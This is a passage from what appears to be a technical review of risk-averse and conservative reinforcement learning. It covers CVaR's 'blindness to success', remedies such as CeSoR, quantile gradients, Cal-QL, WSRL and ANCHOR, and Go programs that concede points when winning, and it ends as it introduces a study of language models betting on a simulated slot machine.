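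Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting problem "blindness to success". A good strategy tends to produce good returns, so the learner discards the runs that used it.

Suppose the agent by the stove initially touches it half the time, with or without a windfall. Returns of −1, 0, 9 and 10 each occur in about a quarter of the runs. With a = 0.3 and batches of 400, the learner keeps the worst 120 runs, of which about 100 return −1 and the rest 0. The threshold is 0, so the agent learns to leave the stove alone when there is no windfall. But the learner never keeps runs with a windfall. If the agent stores its behavior in the two situations separately, it will keep touching the stove after half of its windfalls, however long it trains. In a neural network, what the agent learns in one situation might carry over to the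 other, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

With a = 0.1, the agent doesn't learn even the first lesson. All 40 runs it keeps have a return of −1, so the threshold is also −1 and no run falls below it. The next batch therefore comes from the same policy.

Greenberg and colleagues call this a *tail barrier*. It exists when the worst fraction β of runs all have the same return and β is larger than a. They prove that the probability of getting past the barrier within n updates is at most

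n × exp(−2N(β − a)²),

where N is the number of runs in a batch. In the stove example, β is 0.25, so the probability of escaping within 10,000 updates is at most about 0.015 percent. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they estimate the threshold more accurately. For narrow barriers the theorem is less informative. If β were 0.15, the bound would exceed 1 after eight updates and so would rule nothing out.

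Their first experiment had a very wide barrier. An agent in a maze loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32, and gains 16 at the goal. A guard is present on the short route in 20 percent of runs and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. The guard therefore takes 6.4 points per run on average, less than the agent would lose by taking the extra steps on the long route. So the short route has the better mean, but the long route has the better CVaR at a = 0.05.

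Early in training, the standard CVaR learner took the long route in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5 percent, which were the runs kept for learning. After about ten updates, the agent reached neither the goal nor the guard in any of the kept runs in most batches. Those runs all returned −32, and learning stopped.

| Training method | Mean return | Average over the worst 5 percent |
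|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The researchers' remedy, CeSoR, starts by counting all runs and gradually reduces the fraction it counts, reaching a after 80 percent of training. It also identifies which conditions produce the worst runs and presents them more often, here by making guards more common and tolls higher. Weights in the update correct for the altered conditions. With only the gradual reduction, the agent learned the short route. Changing only the conditions left it as blind to good strategies as before. With both changes, the agent saw good strategies under bad conditions and learned the long route.

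Early in CeSoR training, the agent by the stove would have a reason to leave the stove alone after a windfall. Once the fraction shrinks, windfall runs again stop counting, and the agent would have to retain the lesson without further practice. The method also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than in the real world.

In the second experiment, a car had to follow an erratic driver who occasionally braked hard. With a = 0.01, the standard CVaR learner used at most four runs from each batch of 400. It stayed too far behind and had a worse CVaR than ordinary policy gradient, which followed closely and sometimes crashed. CeSoR kept a safe gap without falling as far behind as the standard learner, and it improved CVaR by 28 percent compared with the other two methods.

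The third experiment comes closest to testing caution in mild conditions. An agent managed between 3 and 10 servers during simulated hours of web traffic, with a sudden peak about once every 72 hours. Four servers could handle ordinary demand. The standard CVaR learner always ran eight, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when a peak came. CeSoR's average cost was 33 percent lower than the standard learner's, and its cost in the worst 1 percent of hours was 17 percent lower. The standard learner's three extra servers in quiet hours were therefore excess caution, since CeSoR did better on both measures without them. Compared with ordinary policy gradient, CeSoR cost 7 percent more on average and 44 percent less in the worst hours.

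Blindness to success also occurs outside policy gradient methods. In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues also tried a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. When trained to choose actions by CVaR, it ended with the same −32 in every run.

### Learning from every run

More recent methods try to use the discarded runs. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below a, where the quantile at level 0.05, for example, is the return that 5 percent of runs fall below. Their objective is

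(1 − w) × CVaR + w × average of the quantiles below a,

where w is between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal for any policy, so adding the second doesn't change the goal. But a learner can estimate quantiles step by step, working back from later states to earlier ones, and can therefore use data from every run.

During training, the method tracks the reward collected so far to determine which quantile matters next. After an unexpectedly large reward, the agent needs less from the rest of the run, so the relevant quantile moves toward the worst outcomes. But the finished policy sees only the current state, so it can respond to past luck only if the state contains some sign of it.

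Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks, with ten training runs each. They used batches of only 20 episodes, so the standard CVaR learner had two to four episodes to learn from per update. In a maze with a risky shortcut, the standard learner again failed, while the new method quickly settled on the safe route. In a lunar landing task, half of the ground gave a random bonus or penalty that averaged zero. Only the new method came close to landing on the safe half every time, and it had the highest CVaR. In a pendulum-balancing task, the standard learner and the new method both avoided the risky area, but the new method learned faster.

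These results show that a learner can become risk-averse without discarding most of its data. They are less informative about how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious, because the random rewards in the landing and pendulum tasks averaged zero, so an agent lost nothing on average by avoiding them.

Quantile gradients also don't remove the indifference above the threshold. In the stove example with a = 0.1, every quantile below a is 0 whether or not the agent touches the stove after the windfall.

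*Return capping*, a 2025 method that Luo and Delage used for comparison, makes the indifference even more explicit. It replaces any run's return above b with b, then trains on all runs as usual. With b = 0, the burn reduces the actual return after a windfall from 10 to 9, but the capped return is 0 either way. So the agent trains on plenty of windfalls, but the training signal doesn't penalize the burn.

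Keramati and colleagues addressed the shortage of data by changing how the agent explores. For an action tried n times, their method takes a share c/√n of the probability from the worst returns and moves it to the highest possible return. With c = 1, the agent ignores the worst 10 percent of outcomes after 100 tries and the worst 1 percent after 10,000. As with UCB, this makes actions the agent has rarely tried look attractive. In simulations of machine maintenance, diabetes treatment and HIV treatment, agents learned good CVaR policies substantially faster than with simpler exploration. The method gives an agent more chances to discover a good strategy but doesn't change its objective.

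### Training against an adversary

CVaR training discards lucky runs, whereas an adversary can prevent them from happening. If the adversary never allows a windfall, the agent gets no practice with windfalls, so its behavior after one depends on its initial policy and on how it generalizes from other situations.

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) describe two forms of this problem in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while an adversary disturbed it. Methods designed for robustness explored too little and never found the swing-up movement. In the second, the adversary could choose the mass of a pendulum that the agent had to balance. One adversary soon settled on a small mass, so the agent learned to handle only that mass and did badly with others.

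Their method counters this by making the agent optimistic and the adversary pessimistic about anything the learned model leaves uncertain. This encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions and the adversary to try unfamiliar attacks. As data accumulate, the model becomes less uncertain, which leaves less room for optimism or pessimism.

An overly strong adversary can remove the reward an agent needs to learn from, or trap the agent in a poor part of the environment, as Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In their grid world, a standard worst-case plan with a large uncertainty set avoided the path to the goal altogether.

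They also trained simulated running robots while an adversary distorted the robots' sensor readings. Robots trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well at that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. A robot trained for severe attacks could therefore do badly when the attacks turned out to be mild. Robots trained against attacks of randomly varying strength performed more evenly across strengths.

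Their remedy adapts the attack to the agent's situation. At every state, the adversary must leave the agent a fixed share of the gap between its best achievable return without attacks and under the worst attack. If those returns are 10 and 0 and the share is 0.6, the agent must still be able to get 6. In the robot experiment, a share of 0.6 worked best, giving higher returns than fixed or random attack strengths whenever the sensors were distorted and better performance when they weren't.

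Other experiments also found gains in normal conditions. Curi and colleagues found that their robust policies, when tested without an adversary, often did better than policies trained without one. They attribute this to the exploration that an adversary causes. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an agent trained to anticipate the worst interference with its actions beat the comparison methods both with and without interference. On a simulated walking task, it scored 1,936 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,415 for the best alternative.

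*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) tests agents with the adversary removed, while varying physical properties such as mass and friction. The RACER agent performed well across a wide range of these conditions.

Training only in normal conditions has the opposite drawback. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) varied how often an adversary interfered while the agent collected its training data. The agent trained without interference earned high rewards in noise-free tests, but its performance fell sharply under strong attacks.

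Adversarial training therefore doesn't reliably make agents worse in normal conditions. The effect depends on how strong the adversary is and whether the agent still explores. Beukman and colleagues' robots did badly in calm conditions after standard worst-case training, but the researchers had deliberately included an impossible task that took up most of the training.

All these measurements are average returns over whole runs, usually in an environment that is mild from the start. An agent can do well on average and still waste reward in the rare moments after an unexpected gain, so good results in normal conditions are only indirect evidence about whether it becomes careless after such gains.

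### What the remedies cost

One way to remove the agent's indifference under CVaR is to reapply CVaR at each step, so that the agent always considers the worst fraction of what can still happen. As in robust value iteration, past gains then no longer make the agent ignore the burn, and it avoids the stove.

The drawback is that caution accumulates. Consider ten independent bets, each of which wins 2 with probability 0.8 and loses 1 otherwise. At a = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes for a single bet is a loss of 1, so the step-by-step agent declines every bet and ends with 0. But many losses rarely occur in the same run, so an agent that takes all ten bets averages about 6.8 even in the worst tenth of runs. Winning earlier bets would not make the step-by-step agent any bolder.

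The step-by-step rule doesn't break every tie either. Suppose that after the windfall the agent can open a door with a 50% chance of a prize or walk away with nothing. The worst tenth of outcomes is 0 either way, so the two choices tie and the agent may walk away for no reason.

Another option is to maximize a weighted sum of CVaR and the mean. In the stove example, if the mean has weight w, leaving the stove alone scores 5w and touching it after the windfall scores 4.5w. Any positive w breaks the tie, but a tiny w, like a tiny tremble, leaves a margin that is easy to miss.

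A larger weight on average performance can reduce protection against bad outcomes. Rigter and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, proposed by Marek Petrik and Dharmashankar Subramanian in 2012, may sacrifice CVaR for a better mean. In their betting game, the agent that considers only the mean ends with 17.4 more on average than the one that puts CVaR first, but with 5.5 less in the worst fifth of runs. The riskier agent therefore has the higher weighted sum once the mean's weight exceeds about 24 percent. Schott and colleagues' adaptive attacks involve a similar tradeoff. If normal performance has a share of 0.6, the agent gives up 1 point of it only if that improves its worst case by more than about 1.5 points.

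Using the mean only to break ties avoids this sacrifice, which is why the second agent in the betting game did as well as the standard one in the worst fifth of runs. The rule's protection depends on estimating b accurately and knowing the worst outcome each action can lead to. If losses have no known limit, no action passes the test and the agent can't safely become bolder. The rule also doesn't protect anything above b, so with b = 0, an agent that has just received the windfall of 10 would stake all of it on a coin toss that pays slightly better than even odds.

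## Offline-trained agents whose returns exceed their predictions

While CVaR and adversarial training make an agent cautious about bad luck, offline training makes it cautious about actions that its training data doesn't cover, by lowering its estimates for them. Once deployed, such an agent may get higher returns than it predicted simply because its predictions were too low, even without good luck and in the same environment that produced the data. Most of the evidence on offline-trained agents concerns such low predictions, and only a little concerns environments that turn out milder than expected.

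### How the conservative penalty works

These agents choose actions by their *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return that follows from an action in a given state. In training, the agent corrects each Q-value toward a target, which is the reward the action brought plus the Q-value of the next action. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why bootstrapping goes wrong with a fixed record. The first action comes from the record, but the agent's current policy chooses the next one, which may not be in the record. The policy tends to favor actions with inflated Q-values, so the overestimate enters the training target.

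Their remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), chooses the Q-values that minimize

α × [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

The first average pushes down the Q-values of actions the policy currently favors. The second pushes up the Q-values of recorded actions, which partly cancels the first for recorded actions the policy also favors. The squared error keeps the Q-values of recorded actions close to their targets, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares it to an anchor. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

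If the agent could set every Q-value separately, the minimum would be at

Q(a) = target(a) − α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy picks action a and β(a) is the action's share of the record in that state. Suppose α is 1 and the policy picks two actions equally often, while the record contains one of them 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The rare action's Q-value ends up 4 below its target, and the common action's ends up 0.44 above. An action that never appears in the record has no anchor, so the penalty keeps lowering its Q-value for as long as the policy keeps choosing it.

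In the example, the average Q-value of the policy's actions is about 1.8 too low, even though one of the two Q-values is too high. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if α is large enough, this average is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value. Dropping the second average would make every Q-value a lower bound, but a looser one.

The penalty applies only in recorded states. If the recorded data contains no windfalls, training never directly sets Q-values for the states that follow one, so the agent's behavior there depends on how its neural network generalizes from other states. Conservative training therefore doesn't guarantee caution after a windfall.

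### Frozen agents and agents that keep training

Many offline-trained agents stop learning once they are in use. If a frozen policy depends only on the current state, a pleasant surprise can affect the agent's behavior only by taking it to a different state. An agent that expected a return of 2 and received 8 will act the same way the next time it is in the original state. It can't unlearn anything, but it may stay too cautious forever.

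A frozen agent can still adapt if its policy takes the history as an input. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from planning during use, from temporary changes to the network's parameters, and from *online fine-tuning*, which changes the parameters permanently. They argue that designers should prepare offline agents for such adaptation instead of treating them as finished. Excess caution can mean missed opportunities, because an action that offline training has made almost impossible may be hard to recover later, even if experience would favor it. This position paper supports the point mainly with argument and earlier studies.

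Researchers have studied unlearning mostly in online fine-tuning.

### How good results can erase a good policy

Suppose an agent can choose between a good action worth 8, which it estimates at 2, and a poor action worth 4, which it estimates at 1. Both estimates are too low, but their order is right, so the agent takes the good action and receives 8. During fine-tuning it tries the poor action, receives 4 and raises its estimate of that action to 4. Because it still estimates the good action at 2, it switches to the poor one. Its return falls from 8 to 4 because of a result that was better than predicted.

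The good action beats its prediction by even more, so its estimate should rise too. If the reward of 8 arrived at once, a single try would be enough. But bootstrapping can delay the correction. Suppose the good action is the first of four steps, each with an estimate of 2, and the 8 arrives only after the last. If the agent updates the steps in order, the first complete run corrects only the last step, because each earlier step copies the old estimate of the step after it. The correction takes four runs to reach the first step. If the agent tries the poor action before then, it compares that action's 4 with the good action's 2 and switches to the poor action. An agent that replays stored runs might recover, because it can complete the correction without taking the four steps again.

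*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) proposes that underestimation causes unlearning, based on a CQL agent trained on a simulated pick-and-place task. After offline training, the agent's average Q-value was far below the returns it earned. When fine-tuning began, the Q-values jumped and the success rate fell. The agent regained its earlier performance as its Q-values moved into the true range.

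The task didn't change when fine-tuning began, so the result concerns underestimation rather than lucky states. A real windfall can also cause unlearning, as in the stove example, but the experiment didn't include one.

### A floor under the estimates

Nakamoto and colleagues developed calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which stops the penalty from pushing Q-values too low. It needs a *reference policy* whose value is easy to estimate. In practice this is the behavior that produced the record, and its value V in a given state comes from the returns that followed that state in the recorded runs, without bootstrapping.

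The method changes the CQL objective only by replacing Q with the larger of Q and V in the first average. Once a Q-value is below V, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the downward push stops.

Suppose the recorded behavior earns 5 from the state in the example. The penalty then stops lowering the good action's value at 5, so the poor action, at 4, no longer overtakes it. If the recorded behavior earned only 3, the floor would be 3 and the agent could still switch to the poor action. The floor protects against actions worse than the reference policy, but not against every action worse than the agent's current one. With a neural network, the floor also can't hold exactly in every state.

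Nakamoto and colleagues call an agent *calibrated* if, in every recorded state, the average Q-value of its policy's actions is at least the reference policy's true value. To show why this helps, they split the agent's regret into two parts. The first is the best policy's value minus the agent's highest Q-value, and the second is that Q-value minus what the agent earns. Pessimism keeps the second part small, and the floor set by the reference policy's value limits the first. In the example, the floor of 5 cuts the first part from 6 to 3. Their regret bound improves most when the recorded behavior is close to optimal.

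They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks. In four of them, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The others involved kitchen chores with a robot arm, manipulation with a robotic hand, and the pick-and-place task. The table shows averages over all 11. Scores run from 0 to 100, and regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, where 1 is the worst possible. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is another offline method, which never evaluates unrecorded actions.

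| Training method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then fine-tuning without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks. It differed most from CQL on a task where a robotic hand had to turn a pen to a target position. During fine-tuning, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Removing the penalty when fine-tuning starts can make performance worse, as the second row shows.

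A further experiment tested the explanation by training agents for a maze on a narrow record, in which a scripted controller always went from the same start to the same goal. CQL's Q-values were much too low, its performance dropped when fine-tuning corrected them, and it never recovered. Cal-QL showed no drop. With a more varied record, CQL's Q-values needed little correction and the two methods did about equally well. The floor helped only where the estimates were too low, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the timing in the pick-and-place task.

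### The downward spiral

During fine-tuning, Cal-QL keeps training on the old record along with new experience. This takes more computation as the record grows, and sometimes the record is no longer available. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without it. On one of the kitchen tasks, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL also dropped at first, then recovered but struggled to improve on its original performance.

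Zhou and colleagues call the initial drop "unlearning" if the agent may recover from it, and "forgetting" if the damage makes recovery nearly impossible. They trace the damage to a "downward spiral", in which the agent lowers its value estimates for good actions even though those actions are going well.

In the earlier example, suppose the agent takes the good action, whose value it estimates at 2. The action brings no immediate reward and leads to a state slightly different from any in the record, where offline training has pushed the next action's Q-value down to 1. The target for the good action is therefore 0 + 1 = 1, so its estimate falls from 2 to 1, even though the run is on course for a return of 8. Later updates pass the lower estimate back to earlier steps. If the agent is still training with the conservative penalty, the Q-values of unfamiliar actions fall further. The policy may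 lose its original behavior before real rewards correct the estimates.

The researchers varied the share of old data in each training batch between 0 and 25 percent. The less old data they kept, the more its Q-values diverged. Errors on the new data stayed small, so a developer who checked only those errors would have missed the divergence.

Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), first runs the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without any updates. Training then continues from these steps with an ordinary online algorithm without a conservative penalty. In the example, the agent would collect runs that end with 8 before any update could change its estimate of the good action.

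Across seven tasks, WSRL generally learned faster and performed better by the end than other methods that had no access to the old data. Its performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly. In three environments, leaving out the warmup made the results worse or much more variable. Using Cal-QL instead of the ordinary algorithm after the warmup slowed learning.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block's pegs into matching holes. The offline-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of practice, including 11 minutes of warmup, it succeeded in all 20. Another method that used the same recorded data but started without a pretrained policy failed every time, even after 50 minutes of practice.

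### Doubts about a single cause

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that performance often drops when fine-tuning begins. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of its simulated locomotion tasks, contrary to earlier studies. When fine-tuning continued for a million steps in one task, in which a one-legged robot hops, performance fell sharply, recovered and finally exceeded its starting level. Whether fine-tuning appears to help therefore depends on when performance is measured. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with another method, half of 24 runs recovered within about 12,000 steps and all of them within 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy available as a fallback until performance recovers.

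Which remedy works depends partly on how the pretrained policy compares with the record. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared remedies in 63 combinations of task, record and offline method. In 32 of them, the pretrained policy earned clearly more than the average run in the record. In 24 of those 32, methods that protect the policy, such as a warmup, did better than methods that keep the old data. In another 23 combinations, the record was better than the policy, and methods that keep the old data did better in 19 of them.

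One example shows how a warmup can fail. The old data showed better performance than the pretrained policy, and when the agent trained without it, the agent's errors on that data rose above 1,000 and its Q-values diverged. In an example with a strong pretrained policy, the errors peaked near 100 and the Q-values did not diverge. Keeping the conservative penalty during fine-tuning made the early drop smaller but limited later improvement. The warmup ended up better than the penalty in 27 of the 32 combinations with a strong policy.

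Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, question whether low Q-values are the main cause of the collapse. They fine-tuned agents without old data and tried many ways to prevent the early drop. No length of warmup prevented it reliably. Tuning Cal-QL's penalty helped in two mazes but not consistently elsewhere. Penalizing changes to the Q-values slowed those changes, but performance still collapsed.

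The last of these results is weaker evidence against underestimation than it may seem, because a penalty on change also preserves estimates that are too low. In a more relevant test, Cho and colleagues measured how often the agent preferred its new action to the pretrained policy's action when the fully trained agent would prefer the pretrained policy's. This is the mistake in the example with 4 and 2, and its rate did not reliably rise before a collapse. The analysis used only three training runs per task, and they don't rule out that Q-value errors contribute. Still, their results make it unlikely that correcting the Q-values is enough in every task.

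Their own remedy, ANCHOR, acts on the policy. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the pretrained one and gradually removes this penalty over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. In a single state, the ideal policy under the penalty picks each action with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where π₀ is the pretrained policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained policy picks the good action 95 percent of the time, and the misleading Q-values are 2 for the good action and 4 for the poor one. With β = 5, the agent picks the poor action only 7 percent of the time. With β = 1 it does so 28 percent of the time, and with β = 0.2 almost always. A strong enough anchor therefore gives the agent time to correct its Q-values before it acts on them.

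ANCHOR reached an average final success rate of 96 percent across six tasks, compared with 84 for WSRL, 69 for Cal-QL and 62 for CQL. Its early drop was also much smaller. Keeping the anchor at full strength throughout prevented collapse but could limit the final result. The method has little to preserve when the pretrained policy almost never succeeds, and in a very large maze the agent ended below its pretrained level.

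Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found another way agents lose their original behavior, which can happen even when Q-values aren't underestimated. Some agents learn partly by imitating their data. Once the old data is gone, such an agent imitates its own limited recent experience, which erases the pretrained behavior and makes its actions less varied. Stopping the imitation and freezing the pretrained part substantially improved fine-tuning in seven groups of tasks. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another remedy, training a second value function before fine-tuning begins so that an untrained one doesn't disrupt the policy.

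These studies measure what happens when an agent moves from learning on a fixed dataset to learning from its own experience, and they don't single out unexpectedly good results. Many of the drops in performance may have little to do with such results, since new data, lost variety and changing estimates can all damage a policy. If a cautious agent gets worse after good results, a developer can't conclude from the timing alone that the good results caused the decline.

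### Agents that adjust their pessimism during use

A frozen agent can avoid unlearning and still respond to unexpectedly good outcomes if its policy takes into account what has happened so far. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) proves that even the best policy that ignores this history, however pessimistic, can earn far less than an adaptive one.

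One example is a driver whose data covers the main roads well but a shorter side street poorly. A pessimistic agent always takes the main road, while an adaptive agent can try the side street and turn back if it finds trouble. In another example, an agent must leave a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. An agent that misreads the picture and considers only the current state will push the same locked door until time runs out.

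APE-V trains several value functions on the same recorded data and gives them equal weight at the start of a run. After each step, it multiplies each function's weight by exp(−error²), where the error is the gap between that function's Q-value and the reward plus its estimate for the next step. If one function's estimates fit a clear side street and another's fit a blocked one, and the first step produces errors of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights become 88 and 12 percent. The policy takes the weights as an input, so the agent becomes bolder without further training.

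On unfamiliar mazes, APE-V succeeded 79 percent of the time after training on 1,000 mazes, compared with 75 percent for a conservative method. After training on only 200 mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. The gains on standard robot tasks were minor. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because the data for those tasks rarely support several clearly different hypotheses, so adapting helps little. In their door experiment, the agent changes its plan when a door turns out to be locked, which tests recovery from a bad outcome. None of their experiments isolates what the agent does after an unexpectedly good outcome.

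*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) presents CCVL, a method that learns Q-values for every degree of caution at once. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the Q-value is the highest figure that the true value reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ gives a more cautious estimate. During use, the agent favors the values of δ whose predictions best match what it has seen.

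One test compared CQL and CCVL in a small grid world with a goal and deadly lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time in the training data but only 15 percent of the time in the test, which made risky shortcuts more attractive. The chance of walking five steps without a slip rose from 17 to 44 percent. CQL remained too cautious with a moderate or strong penalty, and with a strong one it took the longer route that was more common in the training data. CCVL shifted toward larger values of δ over ten runs and ended up taking the best route.

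This is one of the few experiments in which an offline-trained agent is tested in an environment milder than its training data. CQL was too cautious there, since another agent trained on the same data found a better route. But the conditions were mild from the first step and the researchers scored whole runs, so the experiment tests whether an agent detects a mild environment, not whether it acts carelessly after a sudden gain.

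Hong and colleagues also tested CCVL on 17 Atari games against a version that kept δ fixed. The adaptive version scored higher with all three training records (59 to 56, 110 to 106 and 78 to 65), though the margins of error overlapped for the first two. The games were no easier in the test than in the record, so the gains come from choosing a suitable degree of caution for each game.

Adjusting pessimism in this way carries a risk because a single δ applies to every action. In the simplest version of CCVL, the penalty for an action with n examples in the record is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), with n set to 1 if there are none. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and good results move δ from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty for an action with 100 examples falls from 0.21 to 0.08, while the penalty for an untried action falls from 2.15 to 0.83.

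Suppose the untried action is pressing a button, which the agent's network wrongly values at 1, and the familiar alternative is worth 0. The agent leaves the button alone before the good results and presses it afterward, even though it has learned nothing about the button in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, stays wary of an untried button however well other things go. Hong and colleagues' grid world couldn't reveal this problem, because good results on one path did mean that the other paths were safer.

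## Game programs in winning positions and language models after wins

Some of what Go programs and language models do in favorable situations looks similar to the behavior of agents that plan for the worst case, and people have observed them in such situations far more often than they have observed worst-case agents. Neither is built to plan for the worst case, however. A standard Go program maximizes its average chance of winning, and a language model has no explicit objective about money.

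### Why a Go program gives points away

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. Under the rules described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), each player scores 1 for every point on the board that they occupy or surround at the end, and the second player typically gets a bonus of 7.5. The player with the higher score wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

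AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at Go, first learned to imitate expert moves, then learned only from whether games were won or lost, regardless of the margin. Its developers say they adjusted the network that chose moves toward winning games, which they called the correct goal, and trained a second network to predict the winner from any position.

Suppose that a program with an expected lead of x points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/2)). A mistake that loses 2 points lowers its chance of winning from 62 to 38 percent if it leads by 1 point, but only from 99.995 to 99.988 percent if it leads by 20. Small errors in the program's estimates can easily hide the second difference, so with a 20-point lead its choice between the mistake and the better move is almost arbitrary. A CVaR agent whose return is already above the threshold is indifferent for a similar reason.

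The professional player Michael Redmond often noticed the effect when commenting on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The leading side might be ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go and then win by only 0.5, but giving up these points never made it lose the game.

### When a slack move is safe play

Go players call a move "slack" if it gives up points, but it can still be the best move. Suppose one move gains 5 points but starts a fight that loses the game 2 percent of the time, while another gives up 3 points but loses only 0.5 percent of the time. A player who wants to win should choose the second. Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games prefer simple options when they are winning and seek complications when they are losing.

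A slack move of this kind isn't careless, because it brings a compensating benefit. Some of AlphaGo's late endgame moves seem to have had no such benefit, because the alternatives were no riskier. Even so, they didn't lower the program's return, which was the same for any win, whereas an agent that touches the stove after a windfall does lower its own return. If AlphaGo's users wanted big wins, its designers had chosen the wrong objective. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that behavior becomes arbitrary when the objective scores different actions equally, but not that programs waste the reward their designers built them to collect.

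A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* argues that a larger lead is still valuable because it protects against the program's blind spots. If the program misjudges a fight and loses 10 points, it still wins if it was ahead by 20, but not if it was ahead by half a point. The contributor suggests choosing the move with the larger margin whenever it reduces the estimated chance of winning by less than a small amount, such as 0.01 percent. This is like using the mean to break ties in CVaR, but with small differences also treated as ties to allow for estimation error.

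### Playing for a larger margin

A program has to estimate the score before it can play to increase it. Wu's program KataGo learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the record of who ended up owning each point helps identify that corner in a way the loss alone can't. In Wu's experiments, training on score and ownership made learning noticeably more efficient, even at a strength similar to that of human professionals.

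That is a gain in learning speed. Better score predictions make a program prefer a larger win only if its search also gives the margin some weight, as KataGo's does. *SAI* (2019) measures the disadvantage of giving the margin weight, using a program of the same name that plays on a small 9-by-9 board. The program estimates how its chance of winning would change if either player received bonus points, so it can average its chances over a range of imagined handicaps instead of using only the real score.

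In the example with a lead of 20, suppose the program averages its win probability over every handicap from 0 to 20 points. The 2-point mistake now lowers the average by about 6 percentage points, compared with less than 0.01 before, because many of the imagined games are close.

The table shows results against one weaker opponent. With the ordinary objective, SAI won by an average of 17.4 points as Black and 7.5 as White. The other rows give the points it gained beyond those margins. In the last two rows, the average leaves out the real score and the smaller handicaps.

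| What SAI maximizes | Wins as Black | Points gained | Wins as White | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 97.2% | – | 97.2% | – |
| Average over all handicaps | 89.7% | 9.8 | 96.5% | 9.1 |
| The same, but only when ahead | 96.2% | 17.3 | 95.5% | 16.0 |
| Average over larger handicaps | 70.2% | 10.6 | 85.2% | 21.4 |
| The same, but only when ahead | 91.3% | 23.5 | 90.7% | 28.7 |

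When SAI pursued points only while it was ahead, it gained 16 or 17 points per game and won 1 or 2 percent fewer games, which is close to the variation between runs. So giving up most of those points under its ordinary objective had barely improved its chance of winning against this opponent. With the more aggressive setting, SAI won 6 or 7 percent fewer games even when it used that setting only while ahead. Pursuing points would probably have reduced its win rate more against a stronger opponent.

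### How language models bet after a win

People often take more risks with money they have just won. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson called this the "house money" effect in 1990, and the gambling experiments on language models are based on studies of such human habits.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-2-9B, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each game started with $100. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of winning and paid three times the stake if it won, so the average loss was 10 cents per dollar bet. Every bet was $10 in one version of the game, while the model chose its own bets, from $5 to $100, in the other. Each model played 50 games of each version with each of 32 prompts, for a total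 of 19,200 games.

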